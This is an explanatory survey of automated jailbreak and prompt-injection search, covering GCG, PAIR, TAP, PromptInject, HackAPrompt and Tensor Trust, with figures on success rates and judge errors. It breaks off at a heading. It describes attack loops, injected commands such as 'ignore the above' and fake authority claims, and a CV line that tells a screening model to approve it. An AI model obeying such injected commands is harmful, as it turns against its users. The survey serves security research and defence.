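# Automated search for the wordings that language models obey

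## What is searched for and how success is counted

A language model that refuses a command in one wording will sometimes obey the same command in another. Automated search for such wordings is a branch of AI security research. A program, often a second language model, tries many phrasings of one command on a model and keeps the ones that the model obeys. In 2022 people did this by hand, and many still do, but researchers have increasingly automated the work. Developers run the same searches on their own systems to find weaknesses before others do.

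### Commands in a stream of tokens

A language model takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is an entry in a fixed list of words, pieces of words and symbols. A model trained only to continue text might well answer a question with more questions, so developers train it further to carry out requests. The result is an instruction-following model. Chat assistants run on such models, as do agents, which are programs that also let a model call tools such as an email client or a web browser.

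Software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any email or web page the model has fetched into a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens in that sequence mark whose turn it is. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists them for three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. In each, a marker and the name of a role open the turn, and another marker closes it. Gemma 2's format has no system role. The model has to learn how much weight to give these markers.

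### Who attacks whom

The *target model* is the model being tested for obedience. A *candidate* is one wording of a command, tried on the target. An *attacker model* writes or rewrites candidates, and a *judge* decides whether the target obeyed the command. The judge may be a person, a few lines of code or another model.

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give the number 42. A user asks for the number, and the model refuses. If the user then asks in a different way and the model answers 42, the second input is a jailbreak.

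A *prompt injection* is a command placed in text that the model reads, which the model then obeys against its user's wishes. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside published some examples. Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that told it to output a silly phrase instead, and GPT-3 output the phrase. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives an example with a real victim. A recruiter has a model score CVs, and one applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

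In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. The searches also have different goals. A jailbreak search can look for wordings that make the target model generally compliant, because a model that has begun to comply will often continue. An injection against an agent usually has to produce one exact action, such as sending an email to a particular address, and it fails if the agent complies but uses the wrong address.

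### The objective

Let g be the goal, x a wording and M the target, so that M(x) is the target's response to x. The judge assigns a reward r(M(x), g), which is 1 if the response does what g asks and 0 otherwise. The search holds g fixed and looks for the wording with the highest expected reward:

maximise over x: E[ r(M(x), g) ]

The E stands for an average over repeated runs. The average is needed because models usually pick each token partly at random, so the target may obey the same wording on one run and refuse on the next. When the reward is always 0 or 1, the average is the probability that the target obeys x. If a wording gets the model that should never say 42 to say it in 5 runs out of 100, its estimated expected reward is 0.05.

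In a prompt injection, the response also depends on the surrounding text, and the attacker controls only x. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) formulates the problem for a trained attacker model, which receives the goal and the context and generates wordings. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward of its wordings. The search is then for a model that generates good candidates, rather than for one good candidate as in the simpler version.

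Trying every x is infeasible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives those two models a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which allows about 10^106 different sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each position there would be 10^20 sequences, and a program that tested a thousand a second would need about three billion years. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known gradient method, queries the target 256,000 times to find one 20-token ending, going by the figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which is a large number of queries for a search but covers only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

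A search therefore has to learn from its failures, but a reward of 0 or 1 provides very little information. If a hundred candidates all fail, they all score 0, so the search can't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. Nasr and colleagues remark that a search with only this signal is essentially random. Most methods add a finer score as a guide. Some jailbreak searches use the probability that the target opens its reply with a phrase of agreement. Chen and colleagues argue that this score is a poor guide for injections, since a more agreeable target is not necessarily closer to taking the right action with the right details. Another option is to have a model score each attempt from 1 to 10.

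Any such guide can mislead. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model could choose the phrase that the target was supposed to say. It learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence being tested.

### The loop

Most of the methods repeat the same four-step cycle. Nasr and colleagues call the steps propose, score, select and update, and they used the cycle to break most of the published defences they tested.

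If the goal is to make the target output 42, a round might begin with the attacker model generating eight ways of asking for the number. The program sends each to the target, and a scoring model rates the replies, giving 1 to a flat refusal and 6 to a reply that discusses the number without naming it. The program keeps the two or three best candidates and updates whatever generates the next eight, for instance by showing the attacker model those candidates and their scores. The cycle repeats until the target outputs 42 or the search exhausts its *query budget*, the number of times it may query the target. Chen and colleagues allowed 260 queries for each pairing of a user's task with an injected goal.

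The families of methods differ mostly in what they update. A gradient method swaps tokens in the candidate. An evolutionary search changes its pool of surviving candidates. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights, so what the model learns from one candidate carries over to the next. Human testers follow the same cycle, but they update their idea of what might work.

An *adaptive attack* runs this loop against a particular target and its defence. A *static attack* is a text or template that stays the same whatever the target does. A wording that an adaptive search found on one model can be used as a static attack on another. *Transfer* is a wording's success on a model or task other than the one it was made for.

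### What the attacker can see

How the loop can work depends on the attacker's access to the target, which Nasr and colleagues divide into three levels. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how changing each token of the candidate would affect the score. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. The estimates are rough because gradients describe smooth changes, while text can only change by whole tokens, and a small change in wording can shift the target's behaviour a great deal.

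One level down, the attacker sees the target's output probabilities but not its internals. This is still *black-box* access, but the probabilities can reveal progress before the visible answer changes. If the chance that the reply begins with "42" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the target will still refuse nearly every time, but the attacker can tell that the new wording is better.

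At the lowest level of access, the attacker sees only the finished text, and some attackers may see even less. Someone who plants a command in a stranger's email normally can't read what the stranger's assistant wrote, and at best learns whether the action took place. Chen and colleagues therefore criticise the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues for using the target's full output. An attacker with poor access to the real target can also search on an open model and hope that the wordings found there work on the target.

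### One try or many

The usual measure of success is the *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of trials that the judge counts as successes or the share of goals for which at least one trial succeeds within a stated number of attempts. The second can be far higher than the first for the same attack.

Suppose that the target obeys a certain wording with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a wording that the target obeys 5% of the time, 20 tries give 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Other values follow in the same way:

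| Chance per try | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Which column matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. The right-hand side of the table applies to an attacker who can retry without consequence and needs to succeed only once. If failures leave traces, the operator can limit the attacker's retries, and the left-hand side becomes more relevant. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for roughly this reason, since attackers will probably need several attempts to hone a command.

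Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe the formula's limits in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. It does not apply to an adaptive attack, where each try builds on the last and p changes. It also does not work with an average over many goals in place of p. For example, if the target grants five goals 10% of the time and never grants another five, the average is 5%. With that average, the formula gives 64% after 20 tries, but the expected share of goals achieved is about 44%, because more tries don't help with the second five. And if the operator has switched off the randomness, so that the target always gives the same reply to the same text, asking again gains nothing.

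Confusing the two rates has produced some doubtful rankings. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reexamine a 2023 experiment on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. A method that varies the target's sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, but it was allowed 392 responses per goal and GCG only one. With 392 responses, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The sampling method may still be better, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

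Repeating a plain request can produce much of the success that seems to come from clever wording. Nguyen and colleagues sent a small Llama 2 model 50 undisguised harmful requests once each, and none succeeded. They then sent each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, and a judge model found at least one success for half of the requests. The Llama model is old, and nobody has properly validated the judge, though an informal check by hand gave a similar figure of 42%. Still, the experiment suggests that any new attack should have to beat the plain request repeated the same number of times.

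### Who decides that it worked

The same 5,000 responses gave a success rate of 100% when any reply without a phrase from a list of refusals counted as a success. Some of the replies that passed were incoherent. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Of eight attacks, this one had the highest success rate under the phrase list, at 96%, and the lowest under the judge model, at 2.7%. For one of the three targets, 31 of 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English.

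Success is usually easy to judge when the goal is harmless, since a program can check whether a reply contains "42". Many prompt injections are nearly as easy to judge, for example by checking whether the agent sent an email. Harmful requests are harder because the judge has to decide whether a reply would really help, and people disagree about that.

More tries also give a judge more chances to pass a failed response by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues consider a hypothetical judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses. With 50 responses per goal and independent errors, it would report success on about 39.5% of goals even if the target never obeyed. This follows from the formula for repeated attempts, with the judge's error rate in place of p.

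Using one judge for every target does not guarantee that success rates are comparable, either. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two targets that each truly obey half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from both. If the judge mostly mistakes failures for successes with the first target and successes for failures with the second, it can report success rates of 60% and 46%. They cite a real case in which earlier researchers found that their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish a judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack, which few jailbreak studies do.

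## 2019 to 2023: from hand-written commands to gradient search

Gradient search for text that controls a language model is older than the hand-written commands that made prompt injection famous. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that would push a model towards one chosen output whatever text followed. The models they targeted did not take instructions. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, another picked answers to questions out of a paragraph, and GPT-2 only continued text. The strings were therefore not commands, but researchers used much the same procedure against chat assistants four years later.

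### Universal triggers

A trigger is universal if it works on any input. Someone who has one can use it without any access to the target, or pass it on to people who could never have found it themselves. Wallace and colleagues looked for the trigger x that solves

minimise over x: E[ L(y, M(x, d)) ]

where d is an input document, M the target model, y the output the attacker wants, and L the loss, a number that falls as the model gives y a higher probability. The average runs over many documents, so a trigger that works on only one review scores badly.

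The search starts from a filler trigger such as "the the the" and replaces its words. Running the model once for every word in the vocabulary would be slow, but the gradient provides a shortcut. A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. If e is the vector of the current token, e′ the vector of a possible replacement and ∇L the gradient of the loss at e, the swap should change the loss by roughly

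(e′ − e) · ∇L

Scoring the whole vocabulary with this formula took less computation than a single run of any model in the study. The estimate is rough, so the program runs the model on the top-ranked replacements and keeps the ones that do best.

Adding a three-word trigger to the start of each review lowered one model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The trigger was a meaningless combination of two participles and an actor's surname. A ten-word trigger lowered accuracy to 13%.

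Another experiment used models that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model relabel as contradictions 99.43% of the sentences that did follow. The search had used two models to find the word, but the word worked just as well on a third, whose accuracy on those sentences dropped from 90.88% to 0.50%. Wallace and colleagues took this as confirmation that the models had learned shortcuts from quirks in their shared training data. That would also explain why the word worked on the third model, which could have learned the same shortcut from the same data.

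The attack on GPT-2 was less precise. GPT-2 fits its continuation to whatever the user wrote, so Wallace and colleagues could not force one exact sentence and aimed for a certain kind of content instead. They also did not try to keep their triggers readable. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) soon produced triggers that looked natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still names irregular wording as the weakness of the older ones, because simple rules can detect it. Once models followed instructions, attackers no longer needed such triggers to get an exact output, because they could ask for it directly.

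### "Ignore the above"

In September 2022, after GPT-3 had obeyed his order to ignore its directions, Riley Goodside tried to protect the translator. He added a warning to its instructions that the text might contain directions meant to trick it, and told it not to follow them. GPT-3 output the silly phrase anyway. A few days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot, built on GPT-3, that replied to posts about remote work. Users quickly got it to post nonsense and reveal its instructions.

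Willison compared the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Databases solve this by accepting commands and data through separate channels, and he hoped language models could do the same. By April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how the models were designed. One of his readers had pointed out the connection to universal triggers.

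In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) replaced the anecdotes with measurements. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and put a hostile command where the user's text would go. Their program, PromptInject, built each command from an order to ignore the earlier instructions, a row of dividing characters, and the string that GPT-3 should output. They varied these parts in turn and counted how many applications the attack succeeded on.

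Small changes to the prompt affected how often the attacks worked. Telling the model to "print" the string succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 35.7% for "say". Adding a divider raised the rate for "print" to as much as 58.6%, and replacing the hostile string with a harmless one raised it further, to 70%. The effect was largest for attempts to make GPT-3 reveal the application's instructions, where three wordings succeeded 2.9%, 12.1% and 23.6% of the time. The test covered 35 applications, so the gap between "print" and "say" amounts to about three applications and could be chance. The gap between the best and worst requests for the instructions is harder to attribute to chance.

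Perez and Ribeiro also concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. Of the five GPT-3 models they tested, attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against the best and 13.8% against the smallest. But the success rates for the three in between did not rise steadily with capability, and a model that follows instructions badly will also follow injected ones badly, so the smallest model's low rate does not show much resistance to attack. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, reports a different pattern for harmful output in general. People wrote 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Larger models were harder to attack if Anthropic had trained them on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, but size made no clear difference for the other kinds of model. The effect of capability on vulnerability seems to depend on what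 developers train the model to do.

PromptInject did not adjust its commands to the target's replies, so by the definitions used here its attacks were static. Researchers still use the same commands as a baseline. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, hid several kinds of hand-written command in long documents and gave them to small open models. The shares below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 100 synthetic documents per task:

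| Task and attacker's goal | No attack | Plain command | Command with "ignore" | Command that claims authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review: a high score | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code review: approval | 13% | 34% | 34% | 87% |
| Email summary: include a link | 0% | 21% | 21% | 70% |

Telling this model to ignore its instructions made no difference, and on the other models the differences were a few points at most, well within the sampling error. Pretending to be someone with authority, such as a conference's organising committee, worked much better on the two harder tasks. But the example that Liu and colleagues print for paper reviews also praises the paper and gives the model a reason to agree, so the claim of authority may not fully explain its success. They also tested the commands on a model trained specifically to resist injection. Injections had succeeded against it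 close to 0% of the time in earlier tests with short texts, but a command that combined several of the old tricks succeeded every time on the synthetic paper reviews.

### What large numbers of people found

Most attackers in 2022 and 2023 worked by trial and error. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) is based on interviews with people who attack language models. One participant describes resending the same prompt or trying every synonymous wording they could think of. Others switched to a formal or servile tone, or used capitals to suggest urgency.

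Two projects recorded that process on a large scale. For *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. In each of ten challenges, an application such as a translation bot had its own instructions, and competitors had to make it output an exact phrase or reveal a hidden key. They solved nine of the challenges within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

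People tried 560,161 prompts in the competition's practice area, and 7.7% succeeded. Of the 41,596 they submitted for points, 83.2% succeeded. The first rate includes attempts made while people were still searching, and the second covers the prompts they chose to keep, so neither is the success rate of a typical attack. Quoting only the second leaves out the failed attempts it took to find those prompts. At least 6,000 of the successful prompts worked only some of the time.

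Competitors often found it hardest to make the model output the exact phrase and nothing else. ChatGPT would output the phrase and then keep talking, which counted as a failure, and one team jumped far up the rankings by finding a way to cut it off. Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the attacks into 29 techniques and found that nearly all prompts combined two or more instructions. They also found that "please" was much less common in successful prompts than in others, and concluded that politeness does not necessarily help. The scoring rules may partly explain this difference, since longer prompts earned fewer points and competitors with a working prompt had good reason to delete every unnecessary word. Some of the top teams partly automated that trimming.

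The second project, *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), was an online game that collected 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defences from its players. Each player wrote instructions meant to make a model output "access granted" only when someone entered a secret code. Other players, who could see neither the code nor the instructions, tried to make the model output the same words and took some of the defender's money if they succeeded.

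Because the game recorded the time of every attack, Toyer and colleagues could watch strategies spread. Players began by asking directly. Several weeks later many were using the same role-play. After that, many used a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat properly and that often made it ignore its instructions. Players could read the attacks that others had used on them, and they copied the best parts into their own. Together they were running something close to an evolutionary search, although no player had set one up. One popular opening line reportedly came from GPT-4, which a player had asked for help.

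Researchers can often guess why a readable attack works. Many players, for example, tried to persuade the model that everything before their own message was a mistake or belonged to some other conversation. Toyer and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether the defender's opening instructions went in the system's turn or the user's, so the markers that separate the turns gave GPT-3.5 Turbo little protection against these attacks.

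The attacks did not transfer reliably. Toyer and colleagues chose three that had looked promising for getting commercial chatbots to tell a joke about a politician, which the chatbots normally refused to do. They then tested each attack on three chatbots with ten phrasings of the request. One attack worked consistently, and the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Those two had probably looked promising by luck, which is a risk when people try many wordings and remember the ones that worked.

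GPT-4 resisted the players' attacks much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison is biased in GPT-4's favour, because Toyer and colleagues had selected the attacks using three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is another reason to doubt that more capable models are always more vulnerable.

### One model writes the tests for another

DeepMind researchers had automated part of this work before any of these collections existed. Human testers are expensive, which limits the number and variety of test inputs. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) A classifier for offensive text flagged tens of thousands of the chatbot's replies.

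They compared four ways of producing the questions:

- In zero-shot generation, the attacker model continues a prompt that calls for questions, without seeing any earlier successes.
- In few-shot generation, the prompt also contains questions that have already drawn offensive replies.
- In supervised learning, the attacker model trains on those successful questions.
- In reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes a question, receives the classifier's score for the reply as a reward, and adjusts its weights to earn more.

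Zero-shot questions were the most varied and the least likely to draw an offensive reply, while questions from reinforcement learning were the least varied and the most likely to draw one. Rewarding the attacker model only for offensive replies gives it no incentive to vary its questions once it has found one that works. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original way of writing. With a weak penalty, the questions succeeded more often but became more alike. This may not matter to an attacker, who needs only one working question, but a developer trying to repair the chatbot learns little from many versions of the same question.

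*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this problem by also rewarding the attacker model for questions unlike its earlier ones. The paper compares the attacker model with human volunteers, none of whom drew a reply that the judge rated more than 50% likely to be toxic. But some of the attacker model's successes are strange. When it asked how to find out whether a cat is a good friend, the target began its reply by politely explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans. The judge rated this 98.7% likely to be toxic, which looks like a mistake. Such mistakes may account for part of the attacker model's lead over the volunteers, because a search will exploit them if they raise its score.

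Perez and colleagues looked for questions that their chatbot would answer badly, and they did not have to overcome a refusal first. Later work keeps the arrangement of attacker model, target and judge, but the target usually resists.

### The same search without an opponent

Like attackers, people who just want a model to do a task well don't know which wording of an instruction will work best. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) automated the choice. Its method, automatic prompt engineering, starts with a few examples of a task, such as "hot" paired with "cold" and "tall" with "short". From these pairs, a language model generates instructions that might have produced them, perhaps "write the opposite of the word" or "give an antonym". The program tests each instruction on other examples of the task and keeps those that produce the most correct answers. It can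 then use the model to reword the best instructions and repeat the process.

In the terms used for attacks, the proposals are candidates and the answer key is the judge. Unlike in attacks, the score is informative from the start. If one instruction gets 40 of 100 test words right and another gets 60, the program can rank the second higher. Attackers who borrowed this loop had no such score to start from, so PAIR, in October 2023, had the attacker model revise its request based on the target's refusals.

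Gaps in safety training cannot explain every effect of wording, because two instructions with the same meaning can get different results from a model that has no reason to refuse either.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues brought gradient search to chat assistants in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They searched for a suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a request, that would make a model comply with requests it normally refuses. On a later web page, Zou and colleagues call their work the first automated jailbreaking method. The claim applies only to models trained to refuse requests, since earlier automated attacks targeted language models with little or no such training.

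The method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), has a lot in common with the search for universal triggers. What it needed was a loss that suits a chat assistant. Suppose that a model has been refusing to give the number 42. The attacker chooses an opening that a willing model might use, such as "Sure, the number is", and defines the loss of a suffix x as

L(x) = −log p(opening | request followed by x)

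The loss is the sum of −log p over the opening's tokens, each given the ones before it. It is about 9.2 if the model would start its reply that way once in 10,000 times, and about 0.7 if it would do so half the time. The loss covers only the opening, so a model may agree and then refuse or say nothing useful.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix and lists, for each position, the tokens that should lower the loss most.
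2. It builds 512 candidates. Each one differs from the current suffix in a single token, which the program picks at random from the lists.
3. It runs the model on all 512 and computes their actual losses.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts the next round from there.

"Coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time, and "greedy" to taking the best candidate of the round without looking further ahead. The gradient serves the same purpose as in 2019. Vicuna, one of the open models that Zou and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a suffix of 20 tokens has about 640,000 possible single swaps. The program tests fewer than one in a thousand of these per round, and the gradient makes it likely that some of them are good.

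A standard run lasts 500 rounds of 512 evaluations each, which gives the 256,000 evaluations that Nasr and colleagues count for one 20-token suffix. The attacker runs them all on a private copy of the model, so no provider can notice or limit the attempts. However, the attacker must have the weights and pay for the computing.

### Transfer to closed models

Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix for many requests at once, on two sizes of the open model Vicuna, so that it would depend less on any one request or model and be more likely to transfer to commercial models. The suffix also worked on other open models and on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

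Schneier on Security's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) lists the success rates as 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 66% for PaLM-2, 53.6% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The post's title calls these attacks prompt injection, but they are jailbreaks in the terms used here. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be why the attacks worked more often on OpenAI's models. If so, Claude 2's low figure mainly reflects how little it resembled Vicuna. The figure does not measure how well Claude 2 would have withstood a search on its own weights.

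Reported success rates also depend on how successes are counted. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists about thirty phrases, taken from Zou and colleagues, and an attack counts as a success if the reply contains none of them. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "illegal" but also "Hello!" and "OpenAI", so a fully compliant reply that opens with "Hello!" counts as a failed attack. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with the same kind of phrase list are a reason to treat success rates from this period as rough.

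Still, the result meant that developers had to prepare for programs that could produce a new suffix whenever a provider blocked the old one. Zou and colleagues point out that hand-made jailbreaks take a lot of effort to design and that providers can often patch them easily.

### Why the suffixes were easy to filter

GCG suffixes look like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. The loss depends only on how likely the model is to produce the desired opening, so the search doesn't favor readable suffixes. Since almost all token sequences are gibberish, the search nearly always ends on a gibberish suffix.

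This makes the suffixes conspicuous to another language model. Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( average of −log p(token | the tokens before it) )

If a model gives each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of 1 in 20, the sentence has a perplexity of 20. A random token may have a probability of one in many thousands, so a string of twenty such tokens has a much higher perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested a filter that rejects requests with a high perplexity, and the filter caught the GCG suffixes. The attacker could add a readability term to the loss, but this rules out most of the available token swaps and makes an already slow search harder.

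The filter can also block harmless prompts, because code, lists and misspelt text can have a high perplexity too. It does not stop fluent jailbreaks. The natural-looking triggers of 2020 had already shown that automated attacks on text classifiers do not have to be gibberish, and attacker models write readable sentences by default.

### Gradient search as a baseline

In 2026 GCG serves mainly as a standard of comparison. A typical example is *LongPIBench*, in which Liu and colleagues include two forms of GCG, both with default settings. One optimises a separate injection for each document, and the other optimises a reusable string to place between the document and the injected command. The paper omits several newer gradient methods on the grounds that they rest on similar ideas.

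However, attacks based on similar ideas can have very different success rates. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, developed a successor to GCG and tested it on a model with a newer defence called Circuit Breaker. Their attack, optimised on Llama 3 and then transferred, succeeded 25% of the time, while GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time even with access to the defended model's weights. The paper also reports transfer rates of 76% for GPT-4o and 48% for o1-preview, two leading OpenAI models of 2024. These results are for jailbreaks, and the gap may be different for injections, but a defence that stops GCG at its default settings may not stop other gradient searches.

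The main limit is still access to model weights, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. The search algorithm is still improving, and in 2026 a project called Claudini had an AI agent rewrite existing gradient attacks and test the results.

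## 2023 and 2024: one model rewrites requests to another

GCG needs a model's weights, and a simple filter can catch its suffixes. In October 2023, less than three months after GCG, Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR avoids both problems by having a language model write the candidate requests. It searches over readable requests and needs only the target's replies.

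### How PAIR works

Perez and colleagues had already combined an attacker model, a target and a judge in 2022. In PAIR, the attacker model also reads the target's reply to each candidate before it writes the next one. The loop has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate. Its instructions state the goal, recommend a style of persuasion and include a few examples.
2. The program sends the candidate to the target, which replies without seeing any earlier attempts.
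3. A judge reads the candidate and the reply and gives a score of 1 or 0.
4. If the score is 0, the program adds the candidate, the reply and the score to the attacker model's conversation. The attacker model comments on what to improve and writes a new candidate.

Suppose the target refuses to give the number 42. The attacker model might first request the answer to six times seven. The target refuses, and the judge scores the reply 0. The attacker model identifies the multiplication as too direct and requests a scene in a bingo hall instead. The target writes the scene, but the caller reads out 17, so the judge gives another 0. Because the target was willing to write about bingo, the attacker model requests the same scene with a winning ticket one higher than 41. If the target writes "42", the judge gives a 1 and the search stops.

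Chao and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker and tested seven targets on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. For each request, they ran 30 separate conversations with at most three candidates in each, for up to 90 queries.

| Target | Requests that succeeded | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
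| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

According to the paper, PAIR often needs fewer than twenty queries. But the averages in the table exclude failed requests, each of which used all 90 queries. For GPT-4, 48 successes averaging 23.7 queries and 52 failures at 90 add up to about 5,800 queries, or 121 per success. Even for Vicuna, the figure is about 22. Both figures are far below GCG's 256,000, although a provider can see and limit every query that PAIR sends.

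The success rates may be too low, because Llama Guard, the open safety classifier that judged the replies, missed 47% of those that a majority of three human experts counted as jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with the experts' verdicts and chose Llama Guard because it rarely labeled a harmless reply a jailbreak.

### Fresh starts and revisions

PAIR's successes usually came on the first or second candidate of a conversation. In conversations of more than 50 candidates, the success rate fell because the attacker model got stuck in a loop, so Chao and colleagues recommend many short conversations. Much of PAIR's success therefore seems to come from having 30 fresh starts rather than from revision.

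Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker model's instructions to see which ones mattered. Without the examples, success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. Without the comments on what to improve, it fell to 87%, but that drop may be due to chance, because what appears to be the same standard set-up scored 88% in another of their experiments. The choice of attacker model made a larger difference. With GPT-3.5 as the attacker, the success rate was 69%, compared with 78% for the much smaller Vicuna. They suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training got in the way.

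PAIR's requests transferred better than GCG's suffixes to most targets. Of the requests that had worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of the suffixes. On GPT-3.5 the suffixes did slightly better, at 57% compared with 52%. Neither kind worked more than about 1% of the time on Llama 2 or the Claude models. Chao and colleagues attribute PAIR's transfer to its readable requests, which they say exploit weaknesses that models share because they learned from similar data.

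### Branching and pruning

PAIR tries one revision at a time in each conversation, so if the attacker model makes a bad one, later revisions build on it. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, December 2023) has the attacker model try several revisions at every step. Its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), also discards poor candidates before sending the rest to the target.

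The attacker model might write four revisions of the request for a bingo scene, one of which asks about the rules of bingo. The target would probably answer that one, but the answer would not contain the number, so a second model, the evaluator, deletes the revision as off-topic. The program sends the other three to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10, where only 10 counts as success. A refusal might get a 1, and a scene in which the caller reads out 41 and 43 might get a 5. TAP keeps up to ten of the highest-scoring candidates, and the attacker model writes four new revisions of each. The search runs for at most ten rounds.

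Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

These averages seem to include failed requests, since PAIR has a figure for Llama 2, where it never succeeded. That figure is exactly 60, which suggests that PAIR was limited to 60 queries per request. TAP could use many more, and did on Claude 3 Opus, so part of its lead on that model may come from a higher limit. On the two GPT-4 models, TAP did better on both measures.

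To separate the effects of branching and pruning, Mehrotra and colleagues removed each in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times to make up for the smaller number of candidates. Without pruning, it fell only to 72%, but the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Branching therefore contributed more to the success rate, while pruning mainly reduced the number of queries. Pruning can also help the search succeed, because off-topic candidates might otherwise fill all ten places.

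Deleting candidates reduces only the number of queries to the target, because the attacker model still has to write them and the evaluator still has to read them. An attacker who worries about being noticed or blocked will care about the number of queries, while a developer testing its own model may care more about the total computation.

PAIR's scores here differ from those that Chao and colleagues published (94% instead of 88% on Vicuna, for example, and 81% instead of 73% on Gemini Pro). The two groups used different requests, attacker models and judges, and with only 50 requests, each one changes the score by two percentage points. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that their judge wrongly counted 13% of failed replies as successes.

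### Variants of a known injection

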